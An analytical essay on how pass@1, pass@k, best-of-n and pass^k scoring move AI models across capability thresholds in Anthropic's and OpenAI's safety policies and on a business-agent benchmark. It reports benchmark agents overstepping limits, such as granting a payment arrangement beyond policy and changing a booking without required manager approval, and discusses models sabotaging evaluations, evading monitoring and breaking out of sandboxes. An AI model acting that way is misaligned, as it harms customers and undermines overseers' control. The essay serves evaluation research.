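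The threshold could also miss stronger models. A model that always solves two of the tasks and never solves the other three has a pass@1 of 40%, but it can't reach the threshold no matter how many times Anthropic tests it.

Anthropic described the rule in two ways that aren't equivalent. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the policy think tank IAPS, quotes the version in Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, under which a model has to pass half the tasks "with at least 10% pass rate (i.e. succeeding at one in ten attempts)". A 10% pass rate is the model's underlying chance of success, while one success in ten attempts is a test result. A model with a 10% solve rate fails all ten attempts 35% of the time, and one with a 5% solve rate succeeds at least once 40% of the time. Distinguishing these two models on a single task, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of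 a false alarm, would take about 150 attempts. IAPS objects instead that the threshold is difficult to translate into a level of risk to society.

### A threshold or a warning

Whether one success in ten is too generous depends on what crossing the threshold was supposed to mean. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy (Anthropic, 2023) required stricter security and deployment measures, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that showed early signs of being able to replicate autonomously. It defined those signs as a 50% success rate on tasks listed in an appendix. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying releases if it could not put the measures in place in time.

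Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, argued in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) that Anthropic had broken with this definition. The policy had set the score as a binding threshold, but the Claude 3 Opus report treated it as only a warning. An Anthropic employee replied that the company's "yellow line" is the score above which it can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, and that it should be lower than the "red line", where the ability is definitely present.

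Another reader checked the appendix and found that the five tasks were examples and placeholders. The threshold was a 50% success rate on the whole class of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours and are simpler steps towards autonomous replication. Stein-Perlman then withdrew the charge.

This seems the better reading, and it makes the one-in-ten rule easier to defend. As the reader suggested, counting any success in ten attempts may have made the threshold cautious enough to serve as a warning. The rule would be a strange definition of the ability itself, because a model that fails nine times in ten at each step would rarely complete a long plan unless it could detect its failures and retry.

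The same reader still thought five tasks made a poor warning line. A model that would pass 60% of the tasks in the wider class would pass two or fewer of a random five 32% of the time, and so stay below the yellow line despite being above the threshold. More attempts at the same five tasks would not fix this.

Anthropic's evaluators concluded that Claude 3 Opus had not crossed any yellow line. They also expected that better prompting and further training could bring out substantially more ability, according to passages Stein-Perlman quotes. Allowing many attempts partly makes up for shortcomings in prompting and training, because a model that succeeds once in ten attempts with poor prompting may succeed much more often with good prompting.

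Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy. In the October 2024 entry, it conceded that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its latest tests, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It also conceded that some tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-n, though it thought the tests were unlikely to have missed much ability.

### Anthropic's thresholds since 2024

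The policy that took effect in October 2024 kept the two-to-eight-hour tasks as a "checkpoint", but defined it as the ability to perform "a wide range" of advanced software engineering tasks. The definition included no success rate or number of attempts. A separate threshold for AI research applied to models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, judged by performance on representative tasks.

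In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly hard and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

The version in force since July is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its threshold for automated research has two alternative conditions, and neither is a test score:

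- Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive costs, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI capabilities are progressing, or Anthropic expects them to progress, at twice the normal rate, and the automation of research is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

The first condition limits the number of attempts through their cost. Suppose one attempt at a research task costs 2% of what a human researcher would cost. A budget of five times the human cost then pays for 250 attempts. The models have to replace the researchers completely, so they must also choose among the attempts, and the same budget must pay for checking them. If checking an attempt costs as much as making it, the budget covers 125 attempts. This process is close to best-of-n with the developer's own models as the verifier, although Anthropic does not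 describe it that way.

The second condition concerns the progress that results, so the number of attempts doesn't matter. In Anthropic's example, a baseline year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing, a measure that combines more hardware with better algorithms. Doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. A company could reach that rate with agents that fail 99 times in 100, provided it can tell from its experiments which attempts worked. A test based on pass@1 could miss this kind of automation.

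But such acceleration may be well under way before anyone can measure it. Anthropic partly allows for this by counting expected progress as well as observed progress, but then the decision rests on a forecast. The company also has to judge how much of the change comes from AI rather than from extra staff or computing.

Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Tests do go out of date quickly, but the lack of detail makes the policy harder for outsiders to check. Under the 2024 policy, anyone with a model's results on five tasks could have worked out whether it had crossed the yellow line. The consequences of passing a threshold are also less firm than before. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that some of the company's earlier unilateral commitments are now recommendations for the whole industry.

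Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.6 as "highly capable, though not fully reliable" on a wide range of tasks that would take a specialist hours, and as reliable on a much smaller set of simpler tasks. This limited reliability is part of the company's argument that the model could not undermine tests for dangerous goals.

That argument is reasonable where a failed attempt would expose the model, because it would then need to succeed the first time. The argument is weaker for sabotage that looks like an ordinary mistake when it fails. Anthropic uses the model heavily for coding and data generation, so even a model that was unreliable at sabotage would have many chances.

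### OpenAI's metrics for attacks and for research

OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini used pass@k for security tests and pass@1 for most tests related to AI research. OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each capture-the-flag exercise, calculated pass@12, and compared the result with the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links capabilities to safeguards. By this measure, o3 completed 89% of the high-school exercises, 68% of the collegiate ones and 59% of the professional ones.

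Without a pass@1 figure, o3's pass@12 of 59% on the professional exercises could correspond to a pass@1 anywhere from 7% to 59%. It would be 7% if every exercise were equally hard, and 59% if o3 always solved some exercises and never solved the rest.

The same card reports pass@1 for software repair, freelance programming and the replication of research papers. OpenAI says it uses pass@1 for software repair because an engineer doesn't have the correct tests in advance, and that reason applies to much of this work. One part of the freelance suite tests selection directly by asking the model to choose the best of several proposed solutions to an issue.

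This division broadly separates work where success is obvious from work where it is not. But an AI company that automates its own research can often measure success well, for example by timing a program or measuring a trained model's error, and keep the best attempt. For those parts of AI research, pass@1 understates how much the company could gain from an unreliable agent.

The GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, uses a wider mixture of scoring rules. The table gives some of them, with the results OpenAI reports for the model:

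| Test | How it counts attempts | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known browser flaws into attacks) | Progress pooled over five attempts | 100% |
| SRE-Bench (analysing programs without their source code) | pass@1 and pass@4 | 99.2% at pass@4 |
| CyScenarioBench (long attacks, run by the security firm Irregular) | Solved at least once, and average success rate | 9 of 10, and 59% |
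| Sandbox Bench (breaking out of restricted software) | Number not given in the text | 10 of 22 |
| Internal research debugging | Number not given in the text | 78% |

ExploitBench's scoring is more lenient than pass@5. It divides each attack into 16 capabilities, and a model gets full credit if any of five attempts ends with the model running its own code on the target. Otherwise, the model gets credit for every capability that appeared in at least one attempt. If one attempt showed six capabilities and another showed two others, the score would be 8 out of 16, even though no single attempt showed more than six.

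Pooling makes sense for a warning, because an attacker might combine the partial results. But it also makes a perfect score easy to reach. Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning effort, so the test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. OpenAI adds that Astra's result may be inflated because its training data included some of the old flaws.

For SRE-Bench, OpenAI reports pass@4 together with the total tokens used across all four attempts. This is good practice because the total includes tokens used in failed attempts. Astra used about a quarter as many tokens as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and raised pass@4 from 68.7% to 99.2%.

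The CyScenarioBench figures are the most informative because they include both measures. Astra solved nine of the ten challenges at least once and averaged 59% across all ten, or about two thirds on those nine. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six at least once and averaged 27%, or 45% on those six. Astra therefore solved more challenges and succeeded more often on the ones it solved.

### One success against a real target

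OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so OpenAI could draw on a few long demonstrations as well as scores from test suites.

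In one of these, Astra had to break into a widely used browser, using up to 64 subagents (helper copies that work on parts of a task). Experts supervised for safety and validation but could not suggest ideas or influence the direction of the research. After 29 hours the model produced a working attack, but the experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. OpenAI asked the model to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours.

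The experts therefore judged that the model's first success didn't count, a judgement the model had not made itself. Their contribution was small, because anyone could have discovered the same thing by trying the attack on the public release. Such a demonstration is strong evidence that the model can do something at least once, though it is little evidence of how often the model would succeed. The success rate matters less for a threshold concerned with attackers who can try again.

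OpenAI is similarly cautious in the card's tests of biological knowledge, where it counts refusals as correct answers because someone might get past the refusal. On one set of multiple-choice questions, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. Like pass@k, the adjusted score is an upper estimate, which suits a decision about safeguards but would be misleading in an advertisement.

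The card's tests of AI self-improvement are harder to interpret. Astra scored 78.05% on real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, equivalent to 32 of 41 bugs, and OpenAI judged this to be below its threshold for High capability. OpenAI doesn't say in the card how many attempts the model got at each bug. If the figure is a pass@1, allowing several attempts per bug might have raised it above the threshold, and OpenAI's researchers could often confirm a repair by rerunning the experiment.

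Another self-improvement test, MLE-Bench Revised, lets an agent submit up to three solutions to a machine-learning competition, see their scores on the hidden test data, and use those scores to improve its work. We count this as one attempt, but access to the scores may make the agent's result higher than it would be on a real problem without a leaderboard.

### Untested parallel versions

A developer can test a model one run at a time and then sell a version that makes several runs at once. OpenAI did this in 2025 with GPT-5, which ChatGPT offered in a "pro" setting that used extra computing for parallel reasoning. OpenAI explained in the GPT-5 system card that it had not rerun its safety evaluations on that setting because it considered the ordinary version's results strong proxies.

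How good a proxy they were depends on the metric. A pass@12 score already credits the model with the best of twelve attempts, so a product that runs a few attempts and picks one should rarely do better than the score suggests. A pass@1 score doesn't account for selection, which raised the success rate from 50% to 82% in the earlier example of a product that makes eight attempts. OpenAI's decision was therefore easier to justify for capture-the-flag exercises than for tests of research engineering.

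The decision probably had little effect on whether o3's successor was safe to release, because parallel runs add little on tasks where the model almost never succeeds. A model that solves a task 1% of the time would succeed less than 8% of the time with eight attempts, even if the best one were always chosen. The developer could check this with little extra testing by running the parallel version on the tasks where the ordinary model comes closest to a threshold. OpenAI did test Astra with many subagents in its browser and operating-system demonstrations, which is closer to how a determined customer would use the model.

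### What a run of failures can rule out

The strongest argument for using pass@k in a safety policy is that a low score is reassuring. Pass@k is the highest success rate that any method of choosing among k attempts can reach. If a model fails even when a perfect grader searches ten attempts for a success, a deployer with ten attempts of the same kind and a worse verifier will fail too.

In 2025, OpenAI built two simulated networks for o3 and o4-mini to attack, a small online shop and a simpler exercise with two machines. Neither model completed either attack by itself or with hints, but both often succeeded when given part of the solution as code. OpenAI therefore did not consider them a high risk for autonomous operations.

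A few dozen failures prove less than they seem to. Suppose a model fails n times out of n. The highest solve rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the model's pass@k could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(k/n).

OpenAI ran 30 trials of the online shop in each setup and 16 of the simpler exercise. Pass@12 could still be 70% after 30 trials with no successes, and 89% after 16. Showing that pass@12 is below 5% would take about 700 failures in a row.

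OpenAI also recorded how far each attempt got. In the online shop, models without help did not get far, which makes a high pass@12 much less likely than the formula allows. The simpler exercise was less reassuring, because o4-mini reached every intermediate milestone without help but did not carry out the final step properly. When attempts are expensive, an evaluator can learn more from partial progress like this than from another dozen failures.

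A low score also applies only to attempts like those in the test. A user with better software, a larger budget per attempt or some expertise may succeed where the tester did not. OpenAI therefore describes its results as lower bounds on what its models can do.

### Turning rare successes into regular ones

Pass@k can also be an early sign of what a model will be able to do after more training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Because the developer has a grader during training, it may be able to use successes that a deployer without a grader could not pick out.

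One common method has the model make a group of attempts at the same task and compares their scores. If all of them fail, the group gives the model nothing to learn from, and the same is true if all succeed. With G attempts in a group, the chance of a useful mixture is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

For a group of 16, this is 81% at a solve rate of 10%, 15% at 1%, and 1.6% at 0.1%. When successes are rare, the formula gives almost the same result as pass@16. So a task the model solves one time in ten is much easier to train on than one it solves one time in a thousand, though enough compute can make up the difference.

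The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy defined an ASL-3 model as one that already had a dangerous ability or could acquire it through additional training and other improvements costing less than 1% of the original training. Under that definition, a 10% solve rate could be serious if a little more training would raise it to 60%.

Experiments give this use of pass@k some support. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Training had mostly made the models more consistent at problems they could already solve occasionally.

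The result also shows how a pass@k threshold can mislead. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of ten tasks, so its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@100 is practically 100%. After training, it always solves seven of the tasks and never solves the other three, so both measures are 70%. The model is now far more useful to someone with no verifier, but a policy that tracked only pass@100 would count the 30-point drop as a loss of ability.

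A model's score before training also doesn't limit what it can do afterward. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for longer and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model beat the original even when both had many attempts, and it solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. Longer training may let a model build one skill on another and so reach solutions it would almost never have found before.

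Pass@k therefore neither predicts nor bounds what a model will do after training. In the ten-task example, a model with a pass@100 of 100% had a pass@1 of 70% after training, and an evaluator could not have told from the first figure which tasks it would no longer solve. The model in *ProRL* failed some problems completely before training and solved them afterward. Both studies used fairly small models, so these effects may differ in size in the strongest current systems.

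Pass@k is still useful as a reason to look more closely. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts at a dangerous task, the evaluator can train a copy on similar tasks with a fixed budget and then measure the copy's pass@1. This directly tests what the 1% clause in Anthropic's first policy was about. If the model never succeeds, the evaluator can still train a copy on easier versions of the task, because a score of zero may only mean that the first step is missing.

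### Official rules and proposals

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting developers' duties under EU law. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models should define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do. They should also use up-to-date methods to bring out a model's full abilities, including adjusting how much computing the model may use while it works.

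The code does not set a number of attempts or choose between pass@1 and pass@k. A developer could define a risk level as solving half of a suite's tasks in one attempt each, or as solving half of them at least once in ten attempts, and both would be measurable. The requirement to bring out a model's full abilities favours generous testing, since a developer that allowed only one short attempt would struggle to argue that it had found the model's limits. But the developer still decides how one success in ten attempts should count towards the risk level.

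Government evaluators have published little about the number of attempts behind their results in developers' cards. The US and UK institutes both tested o3 and o4-mini before release, and the UK institute's tests included autonomy. OpenAI lists the subjects they covered but does not give either institute's scores or attempt counts.

The GPT-6 Astra card also reports the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of the length of mathematics problems that Astra can solve half the time without writing out its reasoning. The estimate is 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Like METR's time horizons, it is based on average success rather than the best of several attempts. OpenAI's summary doesn't give the number of attempts per problem. The institute ran these tests to find out how well Astra could evade monitoring, and they don't set a threshold for autonomy.

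Some proposals would go further and restrict AI to tools that people control. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues against building systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and proposes stricter rules for systems that are strong in more of these respects. It does not specify what success rate or number of attempts would count as high autonomy.

Such a proposal would have to settle the question before anyone could enforce it. A model that solves a task once in ten attempts looks like a tool if an expert has to find the successful attempt, but not if a good enough verifier can find it. A regulator that classified models by pass@1 would miss this change, while one that used pass@10 would restrict many systems that nobody could yet use without close supervision. As with best-of-n, the rule would need to name the verifier. It would also need to say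 who must retest the system when a better verifier appears.

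## How the choice of criterion moves models across an autonomy line

Suppose a rule treats a model as autonomous if it scores at least 50% on a suite of tasks, but doesn't say how to count attempts. Consider four invented models:

- Model A always solves 45% of the tasks and never solves the rest.
- Model B has a 20% chance of solving any task on each attempt.
- Model C has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt.
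- Model D always solves 55% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

Each model gets ten attempts per task. For best-of-10, a verifier accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures, and the deployer uses one of the accepted attempts at random.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | Best-of-10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| B | 20% | 89% | 52% | under 0.01% |
| C | 60% | over 99% | 87% | 0.6% |
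| D | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Above the line | C, D | B, C, D | B, C, D | D |

Models A and D each get the same score under every criterion because their attempts at any given task either all succeed or all fail. For the same reason, neither more attempts nor a verifier would change their scores.

B fails four attempts in five but solves most tasks at least once in ten attempts, so it is far above the line on pass@10. It is only just above the line on best-of-10. Under the best-of-n formula, 53% of accepted attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts at least one attempt on 98% of tasks, so the deployer gets a correct result on 52% of tasks and a wrong one on 46%.

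If the verifier accepted 22% of failures instead of 20%, B would score 49.9% and fall below the line. If it accepted only 5%, it would reject all ten attempts more often, but 82% of accepted attempts would be correct, and B would score 75%.

Model C is above the line on every criterion except pass^10. It has a higher pass@1 than D, but it almost never gets ten attempts in a row right. From best to worst, the order is C, B, D, A on pass@10 and D, A, C, B on pass^10.

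### Business tasks graded on the final records

Real models change places in much the same way on Thinkingbox-Bench, the suite of 507 business tasks. The tasks come from five fictional organizations: a retailer, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk, and a consulting firm's IT and personnel desk. They run in ThinkingBox, Microsoft's software for testing agents.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a task in which an agent helps a hotel guest, played by a second language model, who wants a quiet room. The agent has to ask the guest for the booking reference, then add the preference to the booking, close the support ticket with the right code, and tell the guest that the hotel can't guarantee the room.

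The grader compares the final database with the one correct result. The agent may take the steps in any order, but it fails if it changes an unrelated record or creates a duplicate ticket. In 30 of the 507 tasks, including this one, a language model also checks that the agent's reply meets a specific requirement.

Li and colleagues gave each of 18 models 20 attempts at every task, for a total of 182,520. The table lists the 15 models that reached 40% on at least one measure.

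| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks solved in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 25.4% | 102 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 10.9% | 38 |
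| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 11.8% | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.3% | 84.6% | 6.0% | 18 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 84.2% | 4.6% | 16 |
| GLM-5.1 | 33.2% | 69.8% | 4.8% | 14 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.9% | 78.5% | 3.8% | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 56.2% | 15.5% | 70 |
| o3-pro | 19.3% | 61.5% | 1.3% | 4 |
| Grok-4.3 | 14.4% | 46.0% | 0.7% | 0 |

Most figures in the pass^20 column come from the shortcut formula, which overestimates pass^20. Claude Opus 5's figure appears to be an exception, since it equals the exact share of tasks the model solved every time (241 of 507). Using exact shares for every model would not move any of them across the lines below.

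### Lines at 40%, 50% and 60%

| Line | Above it on pass^20 | Above it on pass@1 | Above it on pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra | The first nine models in the table | All 15 |
| 50% | None | The first seven | All except Grok-4.3 |
| 60% | None | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol | All except Grok-4.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 |

With the line at 50%, zero, seven or fourteen of the 18 models count as autonomous, depending on the criterion. Only four models get the same classification on all three criteria. These are Grok-4.3 and the three models left out of the table (Qwen3.5-9B, Mistral-Large-3 and MiniMax-M2.5), and all four are below the line.

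With the autonomy line at 40%, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra are above it on every criterion, and the three omitted models are always below it. Whether the other 13 models are above or below depends on the criterion. With the line at 60%, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4.3 and the three omitted models are below it on every criterion, and the results for the other 13 again depend on the criterion.

The choice of criterion matters much more here than sampling error. The 95% confidence intervals for the leading models' pass@1 extend three to four points either way, while Kimi-K3's pass@20 is 76 points higher than its pass^20. Sampling error still matters for models near a line. With the line at 60%, only Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have pass@1 intervals entirely above it. The intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 include 60%.

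A revision of the results can also move a model across the line. In August, Microsoft reported a pass@20 of 70.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is above a 60% line. The November version of the paper gives 56.2%, which is below it.

### Where the order reverses

Claude Opus 5 ranks first on pass@1 and pass^20 but ninth on pass@20. Kimi-K3 ranks first on pass@20 and sixth on the other two. GPT-6 Astra is fifth on pass@1, eleventh on pass@20 and second on pass^20. A regulator that wanted to restrict only the three most autonomous models would therefore pick a different group under each criterion:

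- pass@1: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol
- pass@20: Kimi-K3, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B
- pass^20: Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4

The choice of criterion also changes which model is cheaper. Li and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol costs 13 cents per successful attempt, the least of any model, and GPT-6 Astra 29 cents. But when they divide the cost of each model's whole test by the number of tasks it solved on all 20 attempts, Astra is cheaper, at $7.45 compared with $9.76 for Sol.

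The difference is smaller in short programming tasks. Li and colleagues ran eight models five times on each of the 164 problems in HumanEval+. All eight had a pass@1 above 90%, but only four solved more than 90% of the problems in all five attempts. GPT-5.4 had a slightly higher pass@1 than GPT-5.6 Sol (93.9% to 93.3%), but it solved 88.4% of the problems in all five attempts, compared with 92.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.4 would therefore be above a 90% line on pass@1 but below it on consistent success.

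One of those four results, Claude Opus 4.6's, may reflect repetition more than reliability. The model had a pass@1 of 94.2% and a pass^5 of 93.9%, but it wrote exactly the same program in all five attempts on 122 of the 164 problems, and Li and colleagues could not confirm the settings it ran with. Such repetition, like fixing an agent's random choices in advance, raises pass^5 without making the model more reliable.

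### With a verifier of unknown quality

Thinkingbox-Bench reports no best-of-n scores, but a best-of-20 score would lie between pass@1 and pass@20 if the verifier always submitted one of the 20 attempts and did at least as well as a random pick.

At the 50% line, seven models are above with any such verifier, and four are below even with a perfect one. The remaining seven depend on how much of the gap between pass@1 and pass@20 the verifier closes:

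| Model | Possible best-of-20 score | Share of the gap to close to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46% to 85% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43% to 85% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 38% to 84% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% to 79% | 37% |
| GLM-5.1 | 33% to 70% | 46% |
| o3-pro | 19% to 62% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% to 56% | 74% |

Chen and colleagues closed about 17% of the gap between one attempt and 100 by picking the program that Codex rated most likely. A verifier that closed the same share here would bring GPT-5.2 above the line and DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely above it. Weaver closed about four fifths of the gap on its suites, and closing that share here would bring all seven models above the line. But Weaver judged answers to questions, and checking changes to business records may be harder.

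Models whose results vary more between attempts at the same task gain more from a verifier. To reach 60%, Kimi-K3 needs a verifier that closes 7% of its gap, while GPT-6 Astra needs one that closes 13%, even though Astra has the higher pass@1. Astra usually succeeds on every attempt at a task or fails on every attempt, so fewer tasks give a verifier both successes and failures to choose between.

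### How hard the failures are to spot

Simple checks would be poor verifiers for these tasks. The figures given earlier imply that a check that the agent signed off, changed a record and got no error from its last tool call would accept 67% of failures. On a task with a 20% solve rate, only 27% of the attempts it accepted would be correct, even if it accepted every success.

Li and colleagues sorted each model's failures into four types. These are the averages over 14 models:

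| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or a failed search | 80% |
| The agent changed a record, but the result was wrong | 10% |
| The agent ended with an incomplete or contradictory reply | 7% |
| The agent never made a required change | 3% |

The first type accounts for 97% of GPT-6 Astra's failures and 96% of Claude Opus 5's. These failures leave an error in the record of the attempt, but successful attempts can contain errors too. In one successful attempt, GPT-5.4 looked up a customer's membership and got an error because the customer didn't have one yet, then correctly signed the customer up. A verifier that rejected every attempt with an error would have rejected this one.

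The 80% may also overstate how often tool errors are the main cause. Li and colleagues gave each failure one label and checked for tool errors first, so an attempt with both an unrecovered tool error and a wrong change is counted as a tool error.

A verifier can catch other failures only if it has the rules the agent was supposed to follow. One insurance customer asked for more time to pay a $210 bill. The agent found two payment arrangements in the customer's history from the past year, the most the company allowed. It granted a third anyway and told the customer that there were now three, and no tool reported an error.

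A model sometimes makes the same mistake in most of its attempts. *ThinkingBox* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a guest who wanted to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room. Company policy required a manager's approval first, but Qwen3.8-27B made the change without it in 15 of 20 attempts, so a majority vote would have chosen the unauthorized change.

Li and colleagues also found unintended extra changes, such as duplicate records, in 43% of the failed attempts they examined, so a deployer would have to run each of the 20 attempts on a separate copy of the database.

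### How many attempts it takes to change sides

The number of attempts can matter as much as the criterion. Among the invented models, B first exceeds 50% on pass@k at the fourth attempt and on best-of-n at the seventh. C drops below 50% on pass^k as soon as two attempts must succeed. A and D stay on the same side of 50% for any k.

For the real models, the published counts narrow the range of k at which each one could cross the autonomy line. Kimi-K2.6, for example, solved 16 tasks every time, 80 tasks never, and the other 411 in 43% of attempts on average. Its pass@k is highest if those 411 tasks were all about equally hard, and lowest if it solved some of them in 19 of 20 attempts and the rest only once. For a task solved only once, a group of k attempts includes that success with probability k/20.

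With two attempts, Kimi-K2.6's pass@k is therefore between 42% and 58%, so it may or may not be above the line. With six it is at least 51%. Applying the same reasoning to the other models, and to pass^k, gives these ranges:

| Model | pass@k first reaches 50% at k = | pass^k first falls below 50% at k = |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 5 to 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 2 to 8 |
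| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 2 to 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 2 to 5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 to 4 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2 to 6 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 to 8 | 1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2 to 10 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 to 15 | 1 |
| o3-pro | 5 to 15 | 1 |

Most of the movement happens within the first ten attempts. At least 12 of the 18 models would be above a 50% line if one success in ten attempts counted as solving a task, as in Anthropic's 2024 rule. Only Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra could be above it if all ten attempts had to succeed.

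Even a small k can change which models clear an autonomy line in the software tests by Raghavendra and colleagues. On a single attempt, GPT-5.4 in Codex scored 43.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code scored 41.9%. They were the only two of 14 combinations of model and software to score above 40%. Both scored 29.2% on pass^3, so no combination would clear a 40% line under that criterion.

Giving every model the same k also ignores differences in price. Li and colleagues estimate that one attempt by Claude Opus 5 costs about as much as four by GPT-5.6 Sol. Based on the published counts, Sol's pass@4 is at least 68%, slightly higher than Opus 5's pass@1 of 66.5%. For the same money, a deployer would do better with four attempts by Sol if they can recognize every success, but with one attempt by Opus 5 if they can't.

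### Training and the mix of tasks

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B further, using the grader's verdicts on 187 tasks outside the suite. Its pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, just above a 60% line. Kundu and Milletari report that the number of tasks it solved in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107 (7% to 21% of the suite). The trained model also left the hotel guest's booking and payments alone in all 20 attempts.

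A modest amount of training put the model above a 60% line on pass@1, but the trained model would still be far below a 40% line if the rule required 20 successes in a row. The improvement may be smaller in other environments, because the training used the same simulated environment as the test.

The mix of tasks affects the result too. Claude Opus 5 has the highest average but scores 49.95% on hotel bookings. If a rule required at least 50% on a single attempt in each of the five areas, Opus 5 would fail, while GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would pass.

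Claude Opus 4.6 varies even more, from 69% on retail tasks to 8% on car insurance. Its overall average of 32% describes neither.

### Limits of the comparison

No regulator has set an autonomy line on these tasks, so the lines at 40%, 50% and 60% are only examples. The reversals in the models' order don't depend on where a line is. A high score is evidence that an agent can process refunds and access requests, but it is only weak evidence that the agent could copy itself to new computers, attack a network or carry out AI research.

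Li and colleagues built the tasks from confidential business cases and replaced all the records with invented ones. They don't claim that the suite represents business work in general, and they left out cases with more than one defensible result. Real work includes such cases, and a grader that accepts only one answer would wrongly fail some attempts at them.

The simulated customers are more cooperative than many real ones because they are designed not to change their minds or misremember details. They do sometimes invent facts, though. In an audit of 19,390 of their replies, two AI judges flagged 6.3% as containing an unsupported or contradictory claim. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked, so the true rate may be lower. An invented fact could still make an agent fail an attempt it would otherwise have passed, which would lower pass^20 more than pass@20.

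Li and colleagues count system errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failed attempts, even though they have nothing to do with the agent's ability. Like grading mistakes, these errors can lower pass^20 far more than pass@1.

In 477 of the 507 tasks, the grader also doesn't check what the agent tells the customer, so an agent that makes the right change but describes it incorrectly still passes.

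The settings probably limited some models as well. Most ran at medium reasoning effort, with each response capped at 4,096 tokens. That is reasonable for comparing customer-service agents at similar settings. To test how dangerous a model could be, evaluators would have to allow more effort and longer responses, which could raise both the pass@1 and pass@20 scores.
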